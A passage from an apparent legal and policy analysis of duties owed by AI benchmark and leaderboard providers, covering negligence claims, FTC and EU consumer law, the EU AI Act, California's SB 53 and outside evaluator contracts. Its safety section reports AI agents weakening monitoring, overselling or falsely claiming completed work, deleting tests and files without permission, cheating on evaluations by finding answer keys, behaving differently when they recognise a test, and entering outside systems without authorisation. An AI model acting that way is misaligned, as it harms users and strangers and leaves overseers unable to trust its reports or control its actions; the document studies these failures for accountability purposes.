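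This is a better rule than liability for every error because it takes little effort to follow and does not punish a provider for auditing its own tests. The main objection is that developers could flood a provider with complaints before each release. But Pyrexx had results from accredited laboratories, and a provider could reasonably ask for evidence of similar quality, such as complete logs that an outsider can replay.

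### CrowdStrike, NSS Labs and the cost of being sued

A developer can also try to stop publication. NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity products, planned to release a comparison at an industry conference in February 2017. CrowdStrike, whose product was included, asked a federal court in Delaware to block the release. It said that NSS had obtained the software through a reseller in breach of CrowdStrike's licence and had tested it with protective features switched off. The judge refused, and NSS published the comparison, which gave CrowdStrike's product a "Caution" rating.

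The companies settled in 2019, and NSS withdrew the result, acknowledging that its test was incomplete, the product was not properly configured, and the published results were inaccurate. CrowdStrike had been right about the test, but it took more than two years to get a correction. The judge's refusal to halt publication still seems sound because the facts were in dispute, and if a company's objections were enough to stop a review, few unfavourable ones would appear on time. NSS closed in 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

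CrowdStrike's use of its licence terms is relevant to AI because some AI companies also restrict benchmarking by contract, as Iterate.ai's unnamed host does. A benchmark provider that breaks such terms could lose in court even if it published nothing false.

Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small publisher a great deal. X.Labs sued IPVM, a technology review site, over articles that criticised its claims about a supposed fever-detection device. IPVM won after what the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes as a drawn-out legal battle. The committee credits anti-SLAPP laws, which allow early dismissal of baseless suits over speech on public matters. Those laws are now slightly weaker in the federal courts of California and neighbouring states, where a defendant whose anti-SLAPP motion fails can no longer appeal immediately and may have to pay for the rest of the case first (Haynes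 Boone, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal*, 2025).

Arena has venture funding and could afford to defend its rankings in court. A university group or the volunteers who maintain HELM probably could not, and might delete a disputed score to avoid the expense, even if it was correct. Making it easier to sue could leave buyers with fewer independent rankings, and most of those left could come from the companies with the closest financial ties to developers.

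### An invented buyer

Suppose a twelve-person insurance broker in California needs a model to summarise policies and buys the one ranked first on a free leaderboard. The model often leaves out exclusions, the clauses listing what a policy does not cover, and the broker spends $50,000 redoing the work and compensating clients. The broker later learns that another model should have ranked first. A hosting fault had cut off that model's answers, and the leaderboard provider had ignored logs that the model's developer sent three weeks earlier.

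The broker could show that the published score was false and that the provider had been careless, but it would have more trouble proving that the error caused its loss. It would have to show that it would have bought the other model if the ranking had been correct, and that the other model would have caught the exclusions. If both models miss them equally often, the ranking error did not cause the loss.

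The broker would also struggle to prove justifiable reliance, because it was buying a specialised tool based on a general ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick's warning that a model whose first place depends on two or three votes may not consistently outperform its rivals in use. The provider's lawyer would ask why the broker had not tried the model first. If the model misses an exclusion in one policy out of ten, a trial on 20 policies has an 88% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Under section 552A of the Restatement, a buyer who was careless in relying on the information recovers nothing.

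A court might never reach these questions. The provider addressed the ranking to everyone and did not know the broker existed, so the broker would probably fall outside the limited group and lose at the start.

Suppose instead that the broker pays the same provider $15,000 to compare four models on 300 insurance documents, and the same fault goes unchecked. The provider knows its client, the purchase the client is considering and the work the model will do. The broker had good reason to rely on a report it commissioned for this decision. It would still have to prove causation, but otherwise it has a strong claim for breach of contract and, where the law allows both claims, for negligent misrepresentation. But if the contract caps damages at the fee, the broker recovers at most $15,000 of its $50,000 loss.

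A subscription to a standard report is harder to judge. If 2,000 firms each pay $5,000 for the same ranking, the provider knows their names and sells the report to help them choose a model, but it does not know what any of them will buy. An Australian court might well treat the subscribers as a definite class. An American court could rule either way, since 2,000 paying firms are a more limited group than the public but much larger than a single client.

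To protect itself better, the broker could ask for a higher cap when it signs the contract, and for a clause requiring the provider to report any scoring error within, say, ten days of learning about it. The clause may protect it more than the higher cap, because the broker could switch models before losing most of the $50,000.

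## What can consumer protection authorities do about a misleading ranking?

A consumer protection authority can act on a misleading ranking without proving most of what the insurance broker would fail to prove in court. It does not have to show that the provider knew a particular buyer existed, or that the ranking caused a particular loss. It has to show that a business misled people, or was likely to mislead them, about something that matters to their decisions. Authorities can therefore act against hidden payments and false claims of independence. They have little power over a provider that chose its weights honestly but badly.

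### The FTC and its guides

The main authority in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the FTC can sue under it, but many states have similar laws that private plaintiffs can use.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency interprets section 5 when an advertiser relies on someone else's opinion. The guides are not binding law, but a company that departs from them risks an FTC case.

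One of their examples, a company's website that ranks wireless headphones, closely resembles an AI leaderboard. If the company takes money for higher places, the ranking is deceptive even if the site never claims to be independent. The company is liable, and the manufacturer that paid may be too. Disclosing the payments would not help, because they determine the order. If manufacturers pay for something else, such as referrals, the company can publish its ranking but should clearly disclose the payments. A ranking method that favors companies because of their relationship with the site is also misleading.

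The guides also cover testers whose findings appear in advertisements. If a manufacturer advertises that an independent testing body approved its product, the body must really be independent, and valid scientific tests must support the claim. The manufacturer need not disclose an ordinary certification fee, because consumers expect testers to charge. But if a drug company pays a substantial share of the cost of an outside study and then advertises the findings, it should disclose the funding in the advertisement, even if the researchers controlled the study's design.

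OpenAI was in a similar position in December 2024, when it announced o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark it had paid for. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI was reporting its own run, not Epoch AI's findings. But if the drug company's duty applied, the acknowledgement in Epoch AI's revised paper would not have met it, because most people who saw the announcement would not have read the paper.

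### LendEDU

In 2020, the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a ranking site that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards and told readers that its information was objective and unbiased. According to the FTC, LendEDU sold its rankings "to the highest bidder". Mondaq reports that the agency found emails between LendEDU's staff and advertisers showing that an advertiser's place depended on how much it paid per click. The FTC also alleged that employees, relatives and associates had written or made up 90% of LendEDU's 126 reviews on Trustpilot, all with five stars.

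LendEDU and three of its operators settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The company agreed to pay $350,000. The order prohibits similar misrepresentations, and each later violation can carry a penalty of up to $43,280.

The deception was about why LendEDU ranked the lenders in that order, so the FTC did not have to show that the order was wrong or which lender was best. This makes the case a useful precedent for AI rankings, where it is hard to settle which model deserves first place. The emails would have been very hard for a reader or a competitor to get. If an AI benchmark provider changed the weights in its ranking after a customer complained, an FTC investigation might find messages that outsiders cannot see.

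### The 2024 rule on reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024; 16 CFR Part 465) is binding, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). Section 465.6, the most relevant section for benchmarks, prohibits a business from misrepresenting that a website or organisation it controls, owns or operates provides independent reviews of a category of products that includes its own. The letter cites a 2017 case against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites.

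An AI developer that secretly ran a leaderboard and presented it as independent would break this rule. OpenAI did not break it with SWE-bench Verified, because it published the benchmark under its own name. Meta's stake in Scale AI is harder to classify because the rule does not define control. Even if Meta controls Scale, it would break the rule only by misrepresenting Scale's leaderboards as independent.

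Section 465.6 does not cover consumer reviews, so it might not apply to a developer that ran a leaderboard based on users' votes. Another section bans paying for reviews that express a particular opinion, which a developer might violate by paying people to vote for its model. But a vote between two anonymous answers may not count as a product review, since the voter does not know which products are being compared. The FTC could probably still treat bought votes as deceptive under section 5, but it usually could not seek penalties for a first offence.

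The rule is still in force. It was in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in June 2026. Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two lawsuits that the FTC announced in October 2026. In one, the FTC used the rule against a company that had allegedly paid rideshare drivers and others to write fake reviews. In the other, it alleged fake reviews but relied only on section 5. That complaint does not identify who created or bought the reviews, and the rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who did.

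### A case built on NIST's rankings

The FTC has also used public test results against an AI company. IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which tests such software and publishes the results. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the algorithms were not among the 100 best on one measure, how often they failed to match two images of the same person. The FTC called the accuracy claim false or misleading, and IntelliVision settled.

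The FTC's case against IntelliVision is the clearest example of an authority acting on a claim about AI performance, though IntelliVision was a seller, not a provider of rankings. The complaint covered presentations to trade customers, so section 5 also protects companies that buy AI. If the evidence against a seller were a commercial leaderboard, the seller could defend itself more easily than IntelliVision could. It could point to overlapping confidence intervals, or to rivals that tested dozens of private variants.

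IntelliVision had also claimed "zero gender or racial bias". Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, noted in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that equal error rates across groups are only one possible definition of an unbiased system. He declined to choose among the definitions, but reasoned that a seller that uses a contested word without defining it must be able to support every reasonable interpretation. By this reasoning, a developer that advertises "the world's most intelligent model" would have to support every reasonable interpretation of "intelligent", while one that advertises first place on a named version of a named index, with a date, would have to support only that claim.

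The FTC's willingness to bring such cases can change. Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. That decision does not undermine the IntelliVision case, because the FTC had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive, whereas it accused IntelliVision of making false claims about its own product.

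### Consumers in the EU and the UK

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers dealings between businesses and consumers. It protects a student who subscribes to a chatbot but not a law firm that buys the same service for its staff.

The EU has since added rules specifically about rankings. Traders must disclose paid placements in search results and tell consumers the main parameters that determine the order, according to EU Monitor. The Dutch consumer authority ACM explains in *Rules regarding the ranking of search results* that, under Dutch law, hiding a payment for a higher place is misleading in all circumstances. For large cross-border infringements, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover.

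Both duties apply to the results of a consumer's search. A fixed list of models is not obviously a search result, though a leaderboard that lets readers filter by "coding" and a maximum price comes closer. The directive's general ban on misleading practices applies even without a search.

It is less certain that the directive covers a leaderboard that sells nothing to its readers. A trader is anyone acting for purposes related to their business, which would include Arena and Artificial Analysis but probably not a university group. The practice must also be directly connected with promoting or supplying a product to consumers. In *RLvS* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a free newspaper was not itself engaged in such a practice when it ran sponsored articles, because the articles promoted other companies' products. The provider of a free leaderboard could make the same argument.

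The European Commission's *Key principles for comparison tools* (2017), which are not a formal interpretation of the law, take a broader view. They call for operators to make their comparisons accurate, transparent and impartial, even when they earn revenue from the companies they compare. Out-Law quotes earlier EU guidance that calls it "an obvious case" when a comparison site belongs to a trader, or is linked to one, and advertises its products. A leaderboard owned by a model developer would fit that description. Arena's position is less clear because it earns money from many competing developers but belongs to none of them.

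In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act covers promoting another trader's product as well as one's own, so a leaderboard provider would have more trouble using the newspaper's argument. The Competition and Markets Authority can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

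### Business buyers in Europe

European consumer law does not protect most of the buyers who rely on AI rankings at work. A separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising, 2006/114/EC, covers businesses. It requires an advertiser that compares its product with a competitor's not to mislead, and to compare relevant and verifiable features objectively. If these rules applied to leaderboards, a low-ranked developer could challenge almost any choice of weights as not objective.

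In May 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out using the rules on comparative advertising against comparison websites. Check24, a German comparison website, scored insurance policies and helped customers take them out. *Comparison websites outside scope of comparative advertising* (2025) recounts how the insurer HUK-Coburg sued over the scores. The court held that a comparison site that does not sell the products itself does not compete with those who do, so the rules do not apply to it. The German court had asked whether a comparison based on grades or points is lawful, but the EU court did not answer, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The UK's rules for businesses derive from the same EU directive. According to Bird & Bird's *Comparative advertising*, the judgment does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

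Arena and Artificial Analysis do not sell the models they rank, so the rules on comparative advertising would not apply to their rankings. Those rules do apply to developers, so if Google advertises a table that puts Gemini above a competitor's model, the competitor can demand that the comparison be objective and verifiable.

The directive's ban on misleading advertising can apply to a provider that promotes its own services. A provider that sold places on its leaderboard while telling companies that its paid reports were independent would be breaking the ban. The directive probably does not cover a free ranking that promotes nothing. A separate EU regulation requires online marketplaces and search engines to explain their rankings to the businesses they rank, but a leaderboard that does not arrange sales is neither. A European company misled by a free leaderboard therefore has less help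 from regulators than an American company would.

### When a developer advertises its rank

A developer can mislead people with an accurately measured rank if customers cannot get the version that earned it, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. The FTC gives the example of a drug company that advertises that a hospital chose its product over competitors. The advertisement is deceptive if the hospital chose the product for a form of packaging that the public cannot get. Advertising the rank of a variant that customers cannot use is very similar.

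The developer can be liable when the provider is not. In another of the FTC's examples, a drug company hides an unfavourable study from an expert who then endorses the drug in good faith, and only the company is liable. If a developer gave Arena one model and released another, and Arena had no reason to know, the developer alone would be responsible for advertising the rank. If Arena knew and published the score without a warning, its own page could also be deceptive. Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that the versions match, and a false confirmation would be strong evidence against the developer.

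A true claim can also become misleading when the product changes. The FTC's example is a contractor who praises a paint that the manufacturer later reformulates. The manufacturer must check that the contractor still approves before it continues the advertisement, but an old post may stay up if its date is clear. Likewise, a developer that updates a model should not keep advertising the old version's rank as if it were current. Advertisers should also account for changes in competitors' products. New AI models appear so often that an undated "No. 1" can be out of date within weeks.

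Advertising the best result from many private tests is harder to judge. The FTC considers it misleading for a manufacturer to send only its favourable reviews to a review site. A developer does something similar if it publishes the best score from many near-identical variants. But the variants may instead be distinct products, and Arena's rules allow the practice. An authority would have a much better case if the developer's own messages showed that it knew the winning variant had won by luck.

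Exact claims also matter in investor lawsuits. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a US securities case over Cruise's self-driving cars, in which the judge let investors sue over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy" but not over "fully driverless". An industry standard defines "Level 4", so the court could test the claim. A court can test a stated score on a named benchmark in the same way.

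### Three cases

The table applies these rules to a provider that does not sell AI models.

| | United States | EU, consumers | EU, business buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden payment for a higher rank | Deceptive, and disclosure would not cure it | Banned in search results, and probably misleading in a fixed list if the directive applies | Reachable only through the provider's advertising of its own services |
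| Disclosed commercial tie that does not affect ranks | Lawful if the notice is hard to miss | Lawful if the notice is clear | Lawful |
| Contestable but honest weights | Lawful | Lawful, but a site with a search function may have to disclose its main parameters | Lawful |

A developer that wanted to buy a better rank would probably not pay for it openly, but it might buy another service from the provider and hope to be ranked higher in return. The ranking would be misleading under the FTC's guides if the provider's method ranked customers higher because they were customers. The guides probably do not cover a developer whose rank rises because of feedback it bought from Arena, since Arena can apply the same method to everyone.

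A ranking provider's disclosed tie to a company it ranks is lawful in the United States only if readers are likely to see the disclosure. The FTC does not accept a notice that appears only after the reader clicks a link marked "more", so a line in an FAQ or a funding announcement would probably fail. The notice does not need full details. A sentence above the ranking such as "Some of the companies ranked here pay us for evaluations" would probably be enough.

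Suppose a provider gives coding 25% of the weight in its index and a hospital thinks 5% would be right. If the provider publishes the weight and describes it truthfully, it has not deceived anyone. The FTC could act if the provider claimed to have fixed its weights before seeing any results and its emails showed otherwise, or if the provider had raised a weight to help a customer. In either case, the FTC would not have to decide whether 25% was a good choice.

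An authority that tried to police the judgement behind a ranking would run into the constitutional protection of speech. In May 2025, the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites on nine published criteria. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the agency never publicly specified the legal basis for the inquiry. NewsGuard had to hand over more than 40,000 pages and eventually sued. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, but appeal judges were still hearing arguments in October about the harm NewsGuard says the agency caused, according to the legal news service Law360. In a similar dispute, a court temporarily blocked the FTC's demand to the campaign group Media Matters after finding that the agency was retaliating against the group.

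NewsGuard's experience suggests that an investigation can be a heavy burden for a rater even if the agency never accuses it of anything. A developer with political influence could try to get an authority to investigate a leaderboard that ranked its model low. Providers would have some protection if authorities needed evidence of a false statement or a hidden tie before opening a case. Providers could also keep dated records of why they chose their weights, so that they could answer a demand for information quickly.

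## What duties apply when a benchmark is used as evidence of safety?

Consumer law protects people whom a business has misled into buying something, but a wrong safety score can also hurt people who bought nothing. If a test wrongly suggests that a model refuses to help fraudsters, the people harmed are the fraud victims, few of whom will have heard of the benchmark. The laws that deal with this make the developer responsible for producing sound evidence and require very little of whoever made the test.

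### How a safety benchmark can fail

When a capability benchmark overstates a model's ability, customers eventually notice the bad work. But a false pass on a safety benchmark can support a decision to release the model, and the failures it missed may be too rare for anyone to notice until one does serious harm. Even a model that passes all 1,000 test prompts could have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n), or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

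People who want something dangerous also ask more than once. Arena published its first ranking of agents' safety on December 3, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the company picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Each of 15 open-weight models attempted every request five times in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five attempts for 28.8% of requests. For MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

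If M3.1 Flash were equally likely to comply with every request, it would have helped at least once in five runs with about 95% of them (1 − 0.558⁵), rather than 68.3%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain requests. On the requests it ever helped with, it helped in about 65% of runs (44.2 ÷ 68.3). An average compliance rate does not show that someone who finds one of these requests can get the model's help fairly reliably.

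Agents can also fail by taking some action before they refuse. 凤凰网 reports that the model did this in 29.5% of cases. A benchmark that graded only the final message would have passed the model in those cases.

Developers also have different incentives on the two kinds of test. On a test for a dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score, and poor prompts, too few attempts or an awkward harness will lower it. Developers sometimes write the test as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it called the model its most aligned and cited a test it had built from an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards. The test may be good, but OpenAI chose the incident, designed the test and announced the improvement.

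In its work on models that cheat in evaluations, NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, without trying to establish whether the model understood that it was breaking an implicit rule. That is enough to decide whether a coding score is valid. For an honesty benchmark, graders also need to know whether the model understood, and they often cannot tell from the logs.

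A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by agents under controlled conditions, found signs of test awareness in some runs, and could not rule out subtler forms. One response is to grade real work, as Zhang (2026), at the non-profit Transluce, did in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of it overselling its success. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. However, real sessions rarely contain the extreme situations behind worries about catastrophe, so they cannot replace staged tests.

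Safety tests can also cause harm. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems without authorisation. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models also took unauthorised actions online during a UK government evaluation. An organisation that runs such tests may therefore owe a duty of care to strangers whose systems its agents can reach, separate from any duty it has to people who read the scores.

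### The 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that benchmarks cover the wrong risks. It used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 194,955 questions against the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. On a sample of 597 questions, the model agreed well with human markers (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies). The model found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research, the abilities a model would need to escape human control. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

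The count covers only six benchmarks, none of which tests dangerous capabilities, so it is unsurprising that it found no questions about self-replication. MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, supplies 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30%. The other four are two tests of reasoning, a test of common misconceptions and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers' survey of what OpenAI and Anthropic used includes SecureBio, a biological-risk evaluation, but they left it out of the count.

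The total is also inflated. MMLU's scored test has 14,042 questions, but the paper counts 115,700, exactly the size of the full MMLU download. The download includes 99,842 practice questions gathered from other datasets for training models. About half of the 194,955 questions are therefore not part of any test that developers report. Removing them would not change the zeros, but it would make the finding sound less sweeping.

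The categories with high coverage are no more reliable. Prandi and colleagues report 88% coverage of harmful manipulation because they count questions about hallucination and bias toward it, and they treat most of MMLU's factual questions as tests of hallucination. They count 844 questions toward loss of control, 813 of them under "misalignment", and most of those 813 are exam questions about ethical theory.

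The paper supports its main conclusion, that popular public benchmarks are not enough on their own as evidence for regulators. But it goes too far in suggesting that no established methods exist for detecting the abilities missing from those benchmarks. Four months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself.

### AILuminate and Arena's Alignment Index

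Two providers have tried to measure safety more directly. MLCommons built AILuminate through working groups of companies, academics and other organisations. Participants include Google and Microsoft, which develop the kind of system AILuminate grades. The benchmark uses prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a chat system in 12 areas, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Half of the prompts are hidden from developers.

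Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference system, which MLCommons makes from existing models. If the reference system gave violating answers to 2% of the 12,000 official prompts, another system could give them to up to 3%, or 360 prompts, and still be graded "Good". The meaning of "Good" also changes whenever MLCommons replaces the reference system. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark is limited by testing only one prompt and one answer at a time, whereas real users can push back after a refusal. None of the 12 areas covers evading oversight, so even the top grade is no evidence about loss of control.

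Arena introduced its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which people used agents to do work. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena reported that alignment was improving with each generation of models, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

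Using real sessions is a considerable advantage because a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. In its main agent ranking, Arena (2026) also assigns models to sessions at random, so that no model gets easier users. If the Alignment Index does the same, its comparisons are fair in this respect. But 90,000 sessions is only about 3,300 per model. If one model misbehaved in 2% of sessions and another in 2.5%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the index could not reliably distinguish them.

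Checking that many sessions by hand is hardly feasible, so the index probably depends on automated judges. Eight days before launching it, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns choosing the better of two answers, which is more subjective than checking for deleted files. Still, a reader would want to know which models did the judging and how often people agreed with them.

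Other tests rank the models differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers on Arena's index. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, which measures how often agents take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key, also ranks Opus 5.5 first, with an 11% probability of cheating. Grok's probability is 78%, the highest figure reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 gamed its scoring in 50.9% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

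These results do not prove Arena wrong. Its users rarely leave answer keys where a model can find them, and Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating in check. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how results can differ between safety tests. It was the second safest of the 15 models in Arena's December ranking, complying with 8.4% of dangerous requests, but attacks that slipped instructions into its prompts succeeded 64.7% of the time in Gray Swan's tests. A model can refuse dangerous requests from users and still follow malicious instructions hidden in its prompts, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from a single "safety" rank which of these was measured.

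The two providers also have different conflicts of interest. Several developers help write MLCommons's rules together, in view of academics. Arena writes its rules alone and sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Either provider could be tempted to choose a test that the big developers can pass, but displeasing one large customer would matter more to Arena.

### The EU AI Act

The Act uses "provider" to mean a developer, and benchmark providers are not "providers" in that sense. Four parts of the Act mention benchmarks or evaluation.

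Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must make these systems suitably accurate and robust, and must declare the relevant accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This provision comes closest to a policy on benchmarks, but it does not require anyone to make a benchmark or keep one accurate.

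Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" and so bring heavier duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the number of users, the amount of training data and the model's autonomy. The Commission may add benchmarks by delegated act, though it does not appear to have done so.

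A high score here brings obligations, so a developer near the line would prefer a low one. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk, and could cite weak benchmark results as evidence. A benchmark provider's ordinary revisions could also move a model across the line. If the Commission had set a threshold of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it on September 3, 2026, with a score of 61, and dropped below it the next day, when a new version of the index gave the same model 55. Artificial Analysis would have had no duty to warn the Commission. A regulator that uses someone else's index needs to name a version and keep a copy.

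Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer relies on a defective benchmark, the Commission can fine the developer, but the Act has no penalty for the benchmark's maker.

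Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer has provided inadequate information or when the Office is investigating systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, which would presumably exclude anyone at Arena. This independence requirement is the strictest condition the Act sets for testers, and it applies only to people working for the Commission.

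### The code of practice and outside evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta refused to sign. The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not caused by a flaw in the method), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them and draw out its abilities as well as likely misusers could, which addresses the incentive to test weakly.

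Neither benchmark would meet these demands alone. AILuminate is more reproducible because MLCommons can give every system the same prompts, though outsiders cannot rerun the hidden half. Its external validity is weaker because its prompts are single-turn, while real conversations can run longer. Arena has stronger external validity because its sessions are real work, but nobody can repeat them, and another team could at most regrade the records.

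A developer that cites a benchmark under the code therefore needs the maker's error rates, version history and evidence on its graders. If the developer pays the maker, it can ask for these in the contract. If the benchmark is free, it can only use what the maker has published or choose another test. The Act binds benchmark makers indirectly in this way, but only those that want developers to use their tests for compliance, and the maker of an academic benchmark loses nothing by ignoring the request.

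The code also asks signatories to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A narrow definition of "qualified" would let more developers use the second exception.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on June 12, invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators. It sought people who had done high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, including tests with access to a model's internal workings, or had produced prominent writing on the subject. The workshop was to cover only evaluators that developers engage, not experts whom the Commission appoints. The Commission's AI Office does not appear to have issued any requirements since.

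Such requirements would bind organisations that take on the role of evaluator. A company that publishes a safety ranking without any engagement from a developer would not be covered, even if a developer quoted the ranking in its report to the AI Office.

### The United States

No federal statute requires developers to have their models' safety tested or regulates those who make the tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, comes closest. Large developers must publish a framework covering how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and report how much outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million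 per violation.

SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a benchmark maker knew of a serious fault and didn't disclose it, a developer that quoted the score without knowing would probably be exempt. The law would not apply to the maker either, so nobody would be held responsible under it for the false reassurance.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have gone further. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a designation if the body lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. The bill did not become law in 2025. Proposals in other states call such bodies independent verification organisations.

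These bills would at least put duties on the tester, but they would also make a false pass more harmful, since it could cause an injured person to lose a lawsuit. A developer choosing among several certifiers would have reason to pick the most lenient, and revoking a designation after an accident does not help the person already hurt. The defence would be easier to justify if it lapsed when a certifier or developer learned of a fault and failed to act on it.

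### Contracts with outside assessors

In late 2026, two developers created duties of this kind by contract. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

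OpenAI arranged embedded assessments with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger on paper, because broad access lets assessors follow up on unexpected findings, which an agreed scope may not allow. OpenAI uses four teams with different methods, so it matters less if one becomes too friendly with the company. The weaker part of OpenAI's terms is that it can ask assessors to delay publication. A report that appears two months after a model's release does little for people who have used the model in the meantime, so much depends on how often OpenAI asks and whether assessors can refuse.

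Both arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Outsiders who rely on a report have no obvious right to enforce the contract, and either company could decline to renew it. But the assessors have access to the developer's systems and records, which providers of public benchmarks lack. They can therefore investigate whether a model scored well because it behaves better or because it learned to recognise the test. AILuminate and Arena's index cannot determine this from a model's outputs alone.

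### Should official use bring duties for the maker?

One reason to impose duties on benchmark makers is that they are often the first to learn that an answer key is wrong, that prompts have leaked or that a grader favours certain models. If a regulator or developer is using the score as evidence of safety, a maker that keeps quiet lets them go on relying on a false pass. Telling users about known faults and keeping old versions available take little effort.

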